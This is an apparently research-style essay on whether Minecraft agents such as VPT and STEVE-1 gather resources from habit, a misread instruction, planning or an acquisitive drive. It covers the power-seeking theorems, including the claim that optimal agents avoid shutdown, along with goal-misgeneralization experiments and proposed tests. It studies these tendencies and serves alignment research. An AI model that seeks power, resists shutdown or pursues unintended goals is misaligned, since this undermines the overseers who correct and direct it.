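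Even this count would include blocks the agent had placed itself, and the BASALT house rules let players break and recover misplaced blocks. A builder who corrects ten mistakes would seem to have gathered ten blocks. Recording where each block came from would separate recovered blocks from wood the agent chopped from a tree or planks it took from a neighbour's house.

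## When gathering would serve a goal that needs no resources

An agent needs no resources to look at the sky once. Looking at it for an hour is harder, because monsters appear at night in Minecraft and can kill the agent. A shelter made from a few blocks of wood or dirt could then help, even though the goal never mentions resources. Before counting the wood an agent gathered as unneeded, an experimenter has to check that it was of no use.

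### Watching the sky overnight

A full day in Minecraft lasts about 20 minutes of real time, and hostile monsters start to appear at nightfall, according to the games news site Sportskeeda. CurseForge, a site for game add-ons, lists ten minutes of daylight from sunrise, 50 seconds of dusk, 8 minutes and 20 seconds of night, and 50 seconds of dawn.

Suppose an agent has to watch the sky for as much of a 20-minute episode as possible, starting at sunrise. For simplicity, assume darkness falls all at once after ten minutes. If the agent has no shelter, a monster kills it at that moment with probability p, ending the episode. The agent can instead spend two minutes gathering blocks and building a completely safe shelter with a view of the sky.

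An agent that stays put watches for ten minutes, and with probability 1 − p it watches for ten more, for an average of 10 + 10(1 − p) = 20 − 10p minutes. An agent that builds is certain to watch for 18 minutes. Building is therefore better when 18 > 20 − 10p, or p > 0.2.

The threshold falls quickly as the watch gets longer, because death cuts off more watching time and one shelter serves for every night. An hour contains three nightfalls, at minutes 10, 30 and 50. If the risk of death is p at each, staying put yields an expected 10 + 20(1 − p) + 20(1 − p)² + 10(1 − p)³ minutes of watching, compared with 58 for building a shelter.

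| Length of the watch | Risk per nightfall above which building pays |
|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | never pays |
| 12 minutes | never pays |
| 20 minutes | 20% |
| 40 minutes | about 5% |
| 60 minutes | about 2% |

The threshold can be much higher under different assumptions. If the agent's shelter works only with probability s, building is worthwhile in the 20-minute case when p × s is above 0.2. For an agent as unreliable as STEVE-1, which built its tower in half of its attempts even with help, the risk would have to be above 40%. Death may also waste less time than the sums assume. In an ordinary survival game a dead player reappears and can carry on, so if dying lost the agent only a minute of watching, a two-minute shelter would never be worth building for a single night.

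The agent gets the same 18 minutes whether it builds the shelter at the start or at minute eight. If the episode might end early, waiting is better, because the agent may never need the shelter. A sensible sky-watcher would therefore start collecting blocks shortly before dusk. The danger of night poorly explains why players and VPT usually chop trees in the first minute.

None of this could have affected the tests of goals that need no items. STEVE-1's episodes lasted two and a half minutes and those of OpenAI's captioned agent lasted five minutes, so an agent that started at sunrise finished in daylight.

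### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The night-shelter calculation covers one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what would be best for an agent across a great many goals. Its results are the main mathematical support for instrumental convergence, so they are the natural place to look for a prediction that agents will gather.

They work with a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards step by step, as the factor of 0.999 did in VPT's training. An optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total. The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

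POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Here V\* is the best total the agent can earn under R when it starts from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity bounded as γ approaches 1.

In their main example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

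Turner and colleagues' theorems compare two actions by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose the first action leaves the agent with at least the options that the second would, once the states are relabelled, and the two lead to separate parts of the world. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. In this sense, "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the optimal policy therefore usually avoids an inescapable end state. With the rules of Pac-Man and an arbitrary reward function, for example, the best policy usually avoids immediate death.

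Death at dusk is an end state of this kind, so the theorems support the bottom of the table above, where an agent with a long watch ahead should take steps to survive. They don't support chopping a tree before a quick look at the sky.

Gathering wood doesn't help with a goal the agent can meet at once, because no later reward remains for the wood to increase. If the agent is rewarded only for its first look at the sky, chopping a log first delays that reward by about 60 steps, which cuts its value by about 6% with VPT's discount. When γ = 0, only the next state counts. Turner and colleagues point out that left and right are then equally likely to be optimal if rewards are independent and identically distributed, however many options lie beyond the next step.

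Another reason is that the theorems about actions need choices that lead to separate sets of states, and an agent that looks up now can still chop the tree later. Turner and colleagues also prove that, for a patient agent, two states have nearly the same power if the agent can move from either to the other in one step. An agent that tilts its view up and down therefore loses almost no power.

Seeking power can waste time for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one first move leaves three long-run outcomes open and another leaves only two of them. The first move leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3). But when rewards are random, the second is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the first is a detour unless the extra outcome is the best one. Similarly, an agent that already has what it needs wastes time by collecting wood "just in case".

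The theorems also do not cover resource accumulation directly. Turner and colleagues conjecture that it occurs when γ is close to 1, and say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Objections and replies

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that shuffling an agent's rewards tells us little about that agent, because it maximises its own reward and not a rearranged one. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down, although it would enter one of the rooms under other arrangements of the same numbers.

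The natural reply is that nobody knows in advance which goals training will produce, so the count is a reasonable guide to an unknown goal. Turner and colleagues make this argument, though they concede that designers have some information, since they usually try to specify a good reward. In a Minecraft test, the experimenter has written the goal down, so there is no need to average over possible goals, and Thorstad's objection looks stronger than it does for unknown future systems. But the objection holds only if the agent has learned that goal. If training gave it a different one, the reply becomes somewhat more convincing.

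In his other main example, Thorstad challenges the counting of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can roam but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, even if the agent does nothing there except count sheep. Defenders can accept this, in which case designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. Or they can answer that a clever agent would see that all those states are much alike, but then the number of states no longer explains why an agent should avoid shutdown. The same difficulty arises in Minecraft, where counting every direction of view as a separate state would make an agent seem to have many options just by looking at the sky.

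Thorstad also separates the claim that a resource would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. He writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank to get it. If an agent's goal is to look briefly at the sky, wood would not help, so even the first claim is false.

Researchers have also tried to extend the theorems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later results that cover some policies short of optimal, and agents that learn their own goals. *The Veto Variable* summarises one of these, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which holds that an agent whose learned goal could be any of those compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The same paper reports a caution from Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, that trained policies do not in general optimise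 their reward. This applies especially to STEVE-1, which learned mostly by predicting what players did next. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a limited form of the convergence claim, but finds it more likely to predict what agents do when they have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which an agent with a tree and two and a half minutes does not have.

### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

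Even if neither the night nor the theorems justify gathering under a short goal, an agent might keep gathering after it stops being useful. To test this, Shah and colleagues built the small grid world of apples, shields and monsters described earlier.

The grid is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects. It loses 1 point when a monster reaches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can hold up to ten shields but gets no points for picking them up. It sees the whole grid and the number of shields it has. Monsters chase the agent, and each one has a 20% chance of moving twice on each turn, so the agent cannot outrun them for long.

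The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and almost never reached the point where no monsters were left. An agent could therefore do well in training either by preferring shields only when monsters were present or by always preferring them, and its training results would not show which preference it had learned.

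The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten runs from different random starting points for each length. Every run lasted at least 3 billion steps, by which time performance had levelled off. They discarded the best and the worst run at each length and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps each.

| Training episodes | Did training include a world without monsters? | Behaviour in 200-step tests |
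|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | Hardly ever | More shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, including after the monsters were gone |
| 100 steps | Yes | Almost identical to the 200-step agents |
| 200 steps | Yes | After the monsters were gone, picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random |

Shah and colleagues plot the numbers of apples and shields as curves without printing the values, so the size of the surplus is hard to state exactly. They place the 25-step agents in the middle of the range between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. On their video page, they describe the agent as failing to "switch completely" to apples.

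An agent that walks about will step on some shields by accident, so a random agent is a useful comparison. After the danger had passed, the 100-step and 200-step agents still acquired shields, but no more than a random agent would, while the 25-step agents acquired more.

The effect took some work to produce. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the paper, the researchers recall from memory that early agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, until the researchers made the monsters faster. Other agents moved almost at random, which the researchers probably fixed by making the items sparser or enlarging the grid. So the experiment shows that training can produce agents that keep gathering after it stops being useful, but not how often this happens. Shah and colleagues make the same point about their examples in general, many of which they designed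 to show the failure.

### Replications and related results

A search turned up no replication of the shield experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization* also describes a gridworld in which an agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. The agent chopped so fast that it wiped out the trees, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period of almost no reward. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) rebuilt that environment as a first step towards repeating the result. Unlike the shield agent, the tree agent had wood as its actual goal and merely gathered it too fast.

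An experiment with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, is closer to the shields, though the model gathered information rather than items. Shah and colleagues showed it ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for each unknown and then answers. Given a sum with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The researchers were looking for a model that treats gathering information as valuable in itself, and this design worked at once.

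A newer language model did something similar with a key it didn't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, steer through small mazes that it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes in this maze, but 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In a third maze, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71%, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key.

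These numbers show only a mild attraction to keys. The model left the useless key alone in 83% of runs in the second maze, and taking it in the third required no extra steps. Nobody had rewarded the model for keys in these mazes, so the attraction presumably came from its earlier training, in which keys in mazes usually have a purpose. A Minecraft agent that had learned players' habits would be drawn to trees in much the same way.

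An agent that learns from people's choices can easily mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, whose assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer vegetables, or she may love ice cream but be looking after her health, and the assistant should act differently in each case. The paper argues that common methods of learning from choices fail to distinguish means from ends, and that in some environments this leads to very bad results. Recordings of Minecraft players contain the same ambiguity, since a player who chops a tree to make a pickaxe presses the same keys as one who enjoys chopping trees.

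The usual remedy is to train agents in situations where the means to a goal is no longer useful. The longer episodes did this for the shield agents. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in CoinRun, a platform game whose coin is normally at the far right of the level. Agents trained that way ran to the right and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. For Minecraft, this suggests that including a small share of recordings in which players have enough wood and leave the trees alone might greatly reduce unnecessary gathering, though nobody has tried it.

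*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* retrained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of another maze from Langosco and colleagues, and found that changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference. A surplus in one trained Minecraft agent might therefore be a quirk of that agent, so a test should cover several training runs where possible.

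### Reading useful and useless gathering

Suppose an experimenter tells an agent to watch the sky until morning. At minute eight it collects a few blocks, walls itself in and looks up. The blocks serve the goal, so gathering them is evidence that the agent plans ahead. Players also build shelters before dark, so the agent could have copied the routine without planning, but a copied routine would be less likely to depend on the length of the watch. The evidence is therefore stronger if the same agent gathers nothing when the watch lasts two minutes.

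If the agent keeps collecting after the walls are up, it resembles the shield agents. Only this surplus points towards a *standing acquisitive tendency*, which means gathering more than the task needs across many different goals, whatever the cause. One night would not be enough to establish it, because the definition requires the surplus to appear under other goals as well.

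## Telling a habit from a drive to acquire

Suppose an agent chops a tree when its instruction is to look at the sky. It might be repeating what players do, misunderstanding the instruction, preparing for something later in the episode, or collecting wood for its own sake. Most Minecraft tests start the agent next to a tree with an empty inventory, where chopping is consistent with all four explanations. A useful test has to put the agent in less ordinary situations, where the explanations predict different behavior.

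### Four explanations of unneeded gathering

A *habit* is gathering triggered by familiar sights or situations because gathering usually followed them in training. VPT takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, but it chooses each action from little more than the current screen and its memory of the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. A long and competent run of gathering could therefore consist entirely of habits, each producing the scene that triggers the next. Searching can also be a habit, since players who start in an open field walk until they find a tree.

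With a *misread instruction*, the agent follows a different goal from the user's. STEVE-1's typed instructions pass through MineCLIP and a second network before they reach the agent, and meaning can get lost at either stage. If "look at the sky" were encoded as something resembling clips of tree-chopping, the agent would chop trees competently for as long as the instruction lasted. An instruction can also trigger a routine without the agent taking in the instruction's details. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a shortcut of this kind in robots, where the instruction only selects a familiar sequence of movements.

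*Useful planning* means gathering items that help the agent reach its goal later, such as materials for a shelter when it must watch the sky all night. The agent may gather items for a use that the experimenter missed. In a dense forest, for example, it might need a few blocks to climb above the leaves.

A *drive* is gathering that an agent pursues as an end, by varied means, and that hinders its given goal. It need not be insatiable. VPT's reward counted only the first eight logs and then favoured planks, tools and ore, so it would more plausibly teach an agent to pursue the next item than to gather wood endlessly. An agent with a mild drive might finish its given task first and collect things afterwards, which a short test would miss.

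| Situation | Habit | Misread instruction | Useful planning | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tree in sight | Much less gathering, perhaps some wandering | Searches if it took the instruction to mean wood | Searches only if wood is worth the trip | Searches |
| Inventory already full of logs | Does what players with full inventories do | Keeps chopping | Stops | Stops only if it has had enough, and may go after better items |
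| Gathering interrupts the goal | Gathers if the sight is familiar enough, whatever the cost | Sees no conflict, because gathering is the goal as it understood it | Gathers only if the later gain outweighs the loss | Gives up part of the goal, but less as the cost rises |
| Items available only by an unfamiliar route | Leaves them | Takes the route only if it would when told to get wood | Takes the route if the items are worth it | Takes the route |
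| Instruction to do nothing | Gathers near trees | Depends on what the instruction turned into | Gathers only if waiting is dangerous | Gathers, since nothing competes with it |

The best way to separate a habit from a drive is to put resources where the agent can reach them only by an unfamiliar route. An experimenter could put logs in a room whose door opens only with a lever. If the agent has never used a lever to get wood, no habit should lead it there. But an agent that can't work the lever would leave the logs alone even if it had a drive to acquire them. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can quickly learn to do it well, for instance with a little extra training. The experimenter could therefore first teach the agent to use levers for something else, such as reaching a pond. If the agent then pulled the lever to get logs without being told to, it would be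 using a new skill to acquire things.

Telling an agent to do nothing is a much less informative test for STEVE-1, which trained on almost no idle frames. If it moved about, that would show little, but walking past a pond and a cow to reach a tree would show more.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a case from psychology in which researchers could not tell for decades which of two explanations was right. Animals that receive electric shocks they cannot stop often fail to escape later shocks that they could. Psychologists proposed that the animals had learned that their actions made no difference. A rival theory was that passivity is the default response to long shocks, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories fitted every shock experiment.

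The theories of passivity in rats made different predictions about what would happen if researchers silenced a particular brain region while the rats were able to stop the shocks. The silenced rats still learned to stop them, but in a new task a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the theory that passivity is the default. Choosing between the four explanations for the Minecraft agents' behavior likewise requires a test on which their predictions differ, and more videos of agents chopping nearby trees would not provide one.

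### Wood that has lost its value

The full-inventory test resembles a standard animal experiment called *outcome devaluation*, which *Predictive representations* (2024) describes. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lowers the value of the food, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and tests whether it still presses the lever when pressing no longer delivers food. A rat that presses to get food should stop, while one that presses out of habit should continue. Rats tend to stop if their training was moderate and continue if it was extensive.

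Giving an agent a full stock of logs devalues wood in a similar way, but the result is harder to interpret in Minecraft. The logs appear on the agent's screen, and players who have plenty of logs usually move on to something else, so an agent that had merely copied those players might stop chopping too. Stopping would therefore not rule out habit, though continuing to chop would be good evidence against useful planning.

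*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that in people, the same action can come from a habit, a goal or both, so its source is hard to infer from behaviour alone. An agent could likewise have both a habit of chopping trees and a mild drive to own wood. Tests like these can show that one explanation is insufficient, but they can't easily show that only one applies.

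### A villager mistaken for a tree

In *Interpretability in Action*, Karolis Jucys and colleagues studied how VPT makes its decisions, using the version OpenAI had trained with the diamond-pickaxe reward. That version takes no instructions and needs wood to earn its reward, so their results concern what triggers gathering when it serves the agent's goal.

Vision models often recognise objects by incidental features, so the researchers looked for a situation that would fool the agent. Villagers are computer-controlled characters, and some wear brown. VPT sometimes attacked villagers standing under trees, but the villagers quickly ran away and the agent stopped. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak tree with a villager, leaving leaves and logs above its head, and surrounded it with four invisible barrier blocks so that it could not leave.

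The agent went for this "villager-tree" most of the time and punched the villager repeatedly. In roughly 30% of episodes it killed the villager, which took about 20 punches. In about 100 runs with two villagers under leaves at equal distances, the agent went to the left one about half the time and to the right one in most of the other runs. In several runs it ran past both towards some trees, and once it turned around and left.

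### What the agent paid attention to

VPT's network has 64 *attention heads*, in four layers of 16. Each head calculates how much weight to give each of the last 128 frames. The heads gave most weight to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier *key frames*, such as the moment when a block broke or a message announced a new tool. The researchers speculate that the key frames help the agent recognise which part of its long task it is doing. One head switched to the current frame whenever the agent looked up, as it does to chop the logs above it. When the researchers erased the agent's memory at every step, it barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything.

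The researchers also recorded a 15-second episode in which the agent ran to the villager-tree, punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up to chop the logs. To find which parts of the network influenced the attack, they replayed the 300 frames repeatedly, each time setting one output of one attention head to zero. With 128 outputs per head, this meant 8,192 trials for every frame. No single output made a difference when the agent was nearly certain to attack or not to attack. When VPT faces a real tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%.

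Images of the network's visual processing suggest why it confused the two. In one layer's response to a picture of the villager and the tree, the researchers found no clear boundary between them. Another technique, which estimates how much each part of the picture influences the agent, indicated that from a distance VPT relies more on a tree's foliage than on its trunk. Such techniques are known to be unreliable, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the set-up, since the villager-tree had real leaves.

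### Goal misgeneralization or habit?

The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent competently pursued an unintended goal in a new situation. It walked up to the villager, aimed properly and kept hitting.

It is hard to say what the unintended goal was, though. Killing villagers doesn't fit, because the agent lost interest when they ran. Chopping trees fits, but the agent was supposed to be doing that at this stage of its task. Attacking anything that looks like a trunk under leaves also fits, but that describes a reaction to a sight at least as well as a goal. The agent seems to have been pursuing its intended goal but directing it at the wrong object.

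Shah and colleagues' definition is broad enough to allow the label. But they chose examples in which the agent was nearly optimal at some other task, and an agent that kills the villager in 30% of episodes is not nearly optimal at killing villagers. Whether or not the label applies, habit seems to explain the behavior better.

Several other observations support the habit explanation. In the recorded episode, the agent attacked the villager for three seconds, about as long as a log takes to break, and then looked up, as a player does after breaking one. In another run it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, and found it empty. When the researchers blanked the agent's whole memory by showing it 128 plain red frames, its probability of attacking a tree returned to nearly 100% within a few frames of seeing the game again, so the sight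 of the tree was enough to trigger the attack.

The researchers also altered the network directly. They recorded its internal activity with the agent in front of a tree and in an empty field, then added three times the difference to the network's activity as the agent played. The agent kept punching the air, even with no trees around. When they subtracted the difference instead, the agent did not punch a tree directly in front of it. So the network's response to the sight of a tree can switch chopping on and off, as one would expect of a habit. The evidence is imperfect because adding the difference also made the agent lose abilities it had before.

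A preliminary attempt at a fix supports the same conclusion. The researchers let the agent attack only when its probability of attacking was at least 99%. It left the villager alone, but still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe before getting stuck trying to dig down through grass. The network evidently gave a lower probability to attacking the villager than to attacking a real tree.

One smaller experiment bears on whether VPT gathers wood regardless of need. The researchers gave it four logs at the start, enough for a crafting table. In most episodes, it crafted with the logs and carried on with its task, so it usually took account of what it had. On the first try, though, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. This looks like a strong habit of gathering wood, but the researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again.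 Since VPT usually used the logs, it is also less likely that it scored poorly at making a crafting table in the MCU benchmark because it ignored its materials.

In the other experiment, the agent started with an iron pickaxe in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the diamond would have earned about 20 times as much reward as chopping the tree, but the agent usually chops a tree first. It chose the tree in one run and the diamond in the next. An agent that chose by reward should nearly always take the diamond, and one that acted from habit should take the tree, but two runs are far too few to show which better describes this agent.

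The researchers compare their work to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat, because they studied one trained network. A VPT network trained from a different random starting point might have treated the villager differently.

### Cows, houses and misread instructions

STEVE-1, which does take instructions, made a comparable mistake when its goal clip showed someone punching a cow and it punched the nearest animal instead. Lifshitz and colleagues describe this overgeneralising as one of the agent's most common mistakes and relate it to goal misgeneralization. They think the agent's ability to generalise probably comes from the MineCLIP embeddings that represent its goals. Generalising helps when there is no cow in the area, because punching a sheep is then about as close as the agent can get to the goal, but it does harm when a cow is standing a little farther away.

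The agent looked for an animal to punch but lost the distinction between a cow and other animals, so it misread its instruction rather than ignoring it. Unneeded gathering can arise in the same way. In *Interpretability in Action*, the researchers told STEVE-1 to "chop trees" in a village, and it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. The agent went for the wrong wooden object, though someone who saw only the wreckage might suspect a strong drive to collect building materials.

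Such errors became less common with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree, the version trained on more data walked to a tree first instead of punching the air. Lifshitz and colleagues give no error rates and suggest that future researchers measure this relationship more closely.

If misread instructions cause unneeded gathering, the gathering should become rarer with more training data of the same kind. Habits might not fade this way, because more recordings of ordinary play also contain more examples of players chopping trees. More training also improves the agent's skill. For example, STEVE-1's log collection on request stayed roughly level until it had trained on 60 million frames, then rose quickly. So a larger model could misread fewer instructions yet collect more logs each time it misread one.

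### Removing the familiar object

Researchers have already tested something close to the no-trees condition with robots. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and text into the movements of a simulated robot arm. The models worked in scenes where they had practised particular tasks, but received instructions for different tasks that were also possible there. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the instructed task in 0.4% of trials on average and the practised one in 78.6%.

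The researchers then removed the object that the old task involved. For one set of new instructions, this raised the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had evidently been drawing the robots away from their instructions. Similarly, a Minecraft agent with a gathering habit should follow "look at the sky" better on a treeless plain, while an agent with a drive to acquire would be more likely to leave the plain and look for trees. The robot experiment can't test for a drive, because an arm fixed to a table can't go looking for the missing object.

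### A test in matched worlds

Researchers could run a similar experiment on STEVE-1 with existing tools. They would start the agent at the same spot in several copies of each world, changing one thing at a time. One copy would have a tree beside the starting point and another would have none in sight. In a third, the agent would start with an inventory full of logs, and in a fourth, the only logs would be behind the lever-operated door. Arghal and colleagues similarly compared their maze with an otherwise identical one without the key.

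In each world, the researchers would give the agent goals that keep it on dry land and need no items, such as "look at the sky" and "open inventory". They would also tell it to "chop a tree" to check that it could gather there. They would count each item the agent picked up and measure how long it spent attacking wood, so that abandoned attempts would also be recorded. Episodes would start at sunrise and last about eight minutes. This would leave plenty of time after the agent first looked at the sky, and the episode would end before dusk, when the agent might have good reason to build a shelter for the night.

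If the agent gathered next to trees but not on the treeless plain, that would favour habit. If it searched for trees and used the lever, habit would be a poor explanation. To tell a drive from useful planning, the researchers would then have to move the logs farther away and check whether the agent kept collecting once the items could no longer help. Rewording the instruction or replacing it with a clip would test whether the agent had misread the goal, because misreading should depend on the goal's exact form.

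### A baseline without an instruction

The researchers would also run STEVE-1 in the same worlds without any goal, to check whether the goal changes what it gathers. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model that saw only images, with no instructions, completed 44.6% of 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions. The tasks were similar enough to those in training for the model to work out what to do from the scene alone. Similarly, a Minecraft agent that gathers nothing when told to "look at the sky" may not be following the instruction, because it might gather nothing at that spot without one either.

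*Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) models habitual behaviour as what an agent does without the goal as an input, and goal-directed behaviour as the same process with the goal added. This matches the difference between π(a | o) and π(a | o, g). However, the unconditional run does not isolate habit, because a drive to acquire resources that the agent had learned in training would also operate without an instruction. The run measures all of the agent's default behaviour, whether it comes from habit, a drive, or both.

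Comparing the agent's behavior with and without an instruction helps identify the other two explanations, that the agent misread the instruction or that the items are useful for carrying it out. If the agent gathers more under "look at the sky" than with no instruction, one of these must be causing the extra gathering. If it gathers equally often in both cases, the instruction doesn't affect gathering. If it gathers less, the instruction suppresses some of the gathering it does by default.

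### Changing the strength of guidance

The baseline is one end of a range that researchers can explore by varying λ, the strength of classifier-free guidance. At λ = −1, the guidance formula gives the prediction without a goal. Lifshitz and colleagues ran their tests at λ = 6 and 7.

Guidance multiplies each action's default probability by r^(1+λ), where r is the factor by which the instruction changes that probability, and then rescales the results. If an instruction lowers the probability of chopping by a third, r is 2/3, and at λ = 6 the weight on chopping before rescaling is about 6% of its default value, since (2/3)^7 ≈ 0.06. If the instruction raises the probability by half, r is 1.5, and the weight is about 17 times the default. So gathering that comes from the default should fade as λ increases, while gathering that comes from the instruction should grow.

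This makes the sweep a good way to detect a misread instruction. It can't distinguish a habit from a drive, because both would be part of the default and would weaken together. Useful planning might produce the same pattern as a misread instruction, since a goal such as "watch the sky until morning" could make gathering more likely.

Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the default would fade only partly. They applied a similar form of guidance to the robot model π0.5. When the model received a new instruction, it completed the practised task instead in 60.9% of trials without guidance and 43.5% with it. Their better version of the guidance, which uses a separately trained model for the prediction without instructions, reduced this to 36.2%.

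*Seeing Is Not Reaching* gives another reason for caution, because an instruction can affect a model both by changing how it processes the image, for example by helping it pick out the target, and by influencing its actions directly. Guidance that compares predictions with and without the whole instruction amplifies both effects. If gathering rose with λ, the sweep would show that the instruction was responsible, but not through which effect.

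### Retraining without survival play

Researchers could test where the default gathering comes from by training an agent on recordings in which nobody gathers, such as the creative-mode footage that OpenAI discarded. If this agent did not collect wood when given unrelated goals, the behaviour probably came from the survival recordings. Otherwise, it must have another cause, perhaps the later training.

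The retrained agent might also fail to gather resources because it never learned how. Lifshitz and colleagues trained one version of STEVE-1 on their recordings without starting from VPT. It collected dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees, even when they showed it a clip of the task. Such an agent would pass any test for unneeded wood-gathering. Researchers therefore have to check that the retrained agent can chop down a tree on request. Its training data may need to include some recordings of players who chop only when asked.

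Removing something from the training data can also have less effect than expected. Lifshitz and colleagues deleted every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about 10% of the total, from the data for the network that converts text into goals. STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt on request, probably because MineCLIP had already been trained on those words. Removing gathering from STEVE-1's own recordings but keeping VPT's weights would leave most of the default gathering behavior in place.

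Schulz and Scheuber recommend two controls for studies that change a model's weights, and both apply here. Researchers should give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on neutral data, in this case ordinary survival recordings, and they should check that unrelated abilities are intact. Without these controls, they could not rule out that a drop in gathering was a side effect of more training or of general damage.

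A cheaper experiment would test the influence of the item rewards by comparing versions of STEVE-1 that start from VPT's basic, early-game and reward-trained models. Lifshitz and colleagues made this comparison for requested tasks. If the rewards had produced a drive to acquire, the reward-trained version should gather more than the others under goals that need no resources, and it should be more likely to search for wood and use the lever. Training STEVE-1 cost about $60 at 2023 prices, so repeating it several times for each starting model would be affordable.

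### How many episodes the test needs

If an agent does some unneeded gathering in a fraction p of its episodes, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. For p = 10% and n = 10, that is 0.9^10, or 35%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, 0.9^n must be at most 0.05, so a researcher needs n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9 ≈ 28.4, or 29 episodes.

| Share of episodes with unneeded gathering | Chance that 10 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
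|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 98% | 1,497 |

The last row shows roughly how often VPT dropped its logs and went looking for trees. The researchers happened to see this on their first attempt and might have thought it was typical if they had stopped there.

STEVE-1 broke no wood in ten episodes under "look at the sky". If it actually broke wood in 26% of such episodes, it would still have a 5% chance of breaking none in ten, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about a quarter at the usual 95% level.

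Comparing two conditions takes more episodes than observing a behavior once. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 60 episodes in each condition, or about 200 to distinguish 10% from 20%. One run of VPT took roughly 15 minutes of processor time in *Interpretability in Action*, so 200 runs would take about 50 hours on a single processor. That is manageable for a few conditions but less so for every combination of world, goal and value of λ, so it would make sense to start with the tree beside the agent and the treeless plain, at λ = −1, 0 and 6.

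The test should also cover several retrained copies, because more episodes can't show whether one network is typical.

### What a positive result would show

Suppose that STEVE-1 searched for wood when none was in sight, used the lever, gave up time on its goal and kept collecting more than it could use. If several retrained copies did the same under many goals, that would be good evidence that agents trained this way have a drive to acquire. It would also show that an agent can follow instructions well in ordinary tests and still have such a drive.

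Finding a drive to acquire in STEVE-1 would not show that learning many goals makes agents acquisitive. Players gather resources in most of the recordings VPT learned from, and OpenAI rewarded one version of VPT for obtaining items. STEVE-1 could have inherited the drive from either source, even if the variety of its goals contributed nothing. The finding would also not confirm instrumental convergence, because resources don't help with the goals used in the test.

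To test the effect of many goals, researchers would need agents that learned without human recordings, such as those Matthews and colleagues trained on long lists of goals in Craftax. They could train one group of agents on the shorter of those lists, another on a list with few item goals, and a third on a list where most goals need items as a means. If the third group collected more items than the others under a goal such as standing next to water, even when collecting slowed them down, that would suggest that an agent can come to treat a common means as an end.

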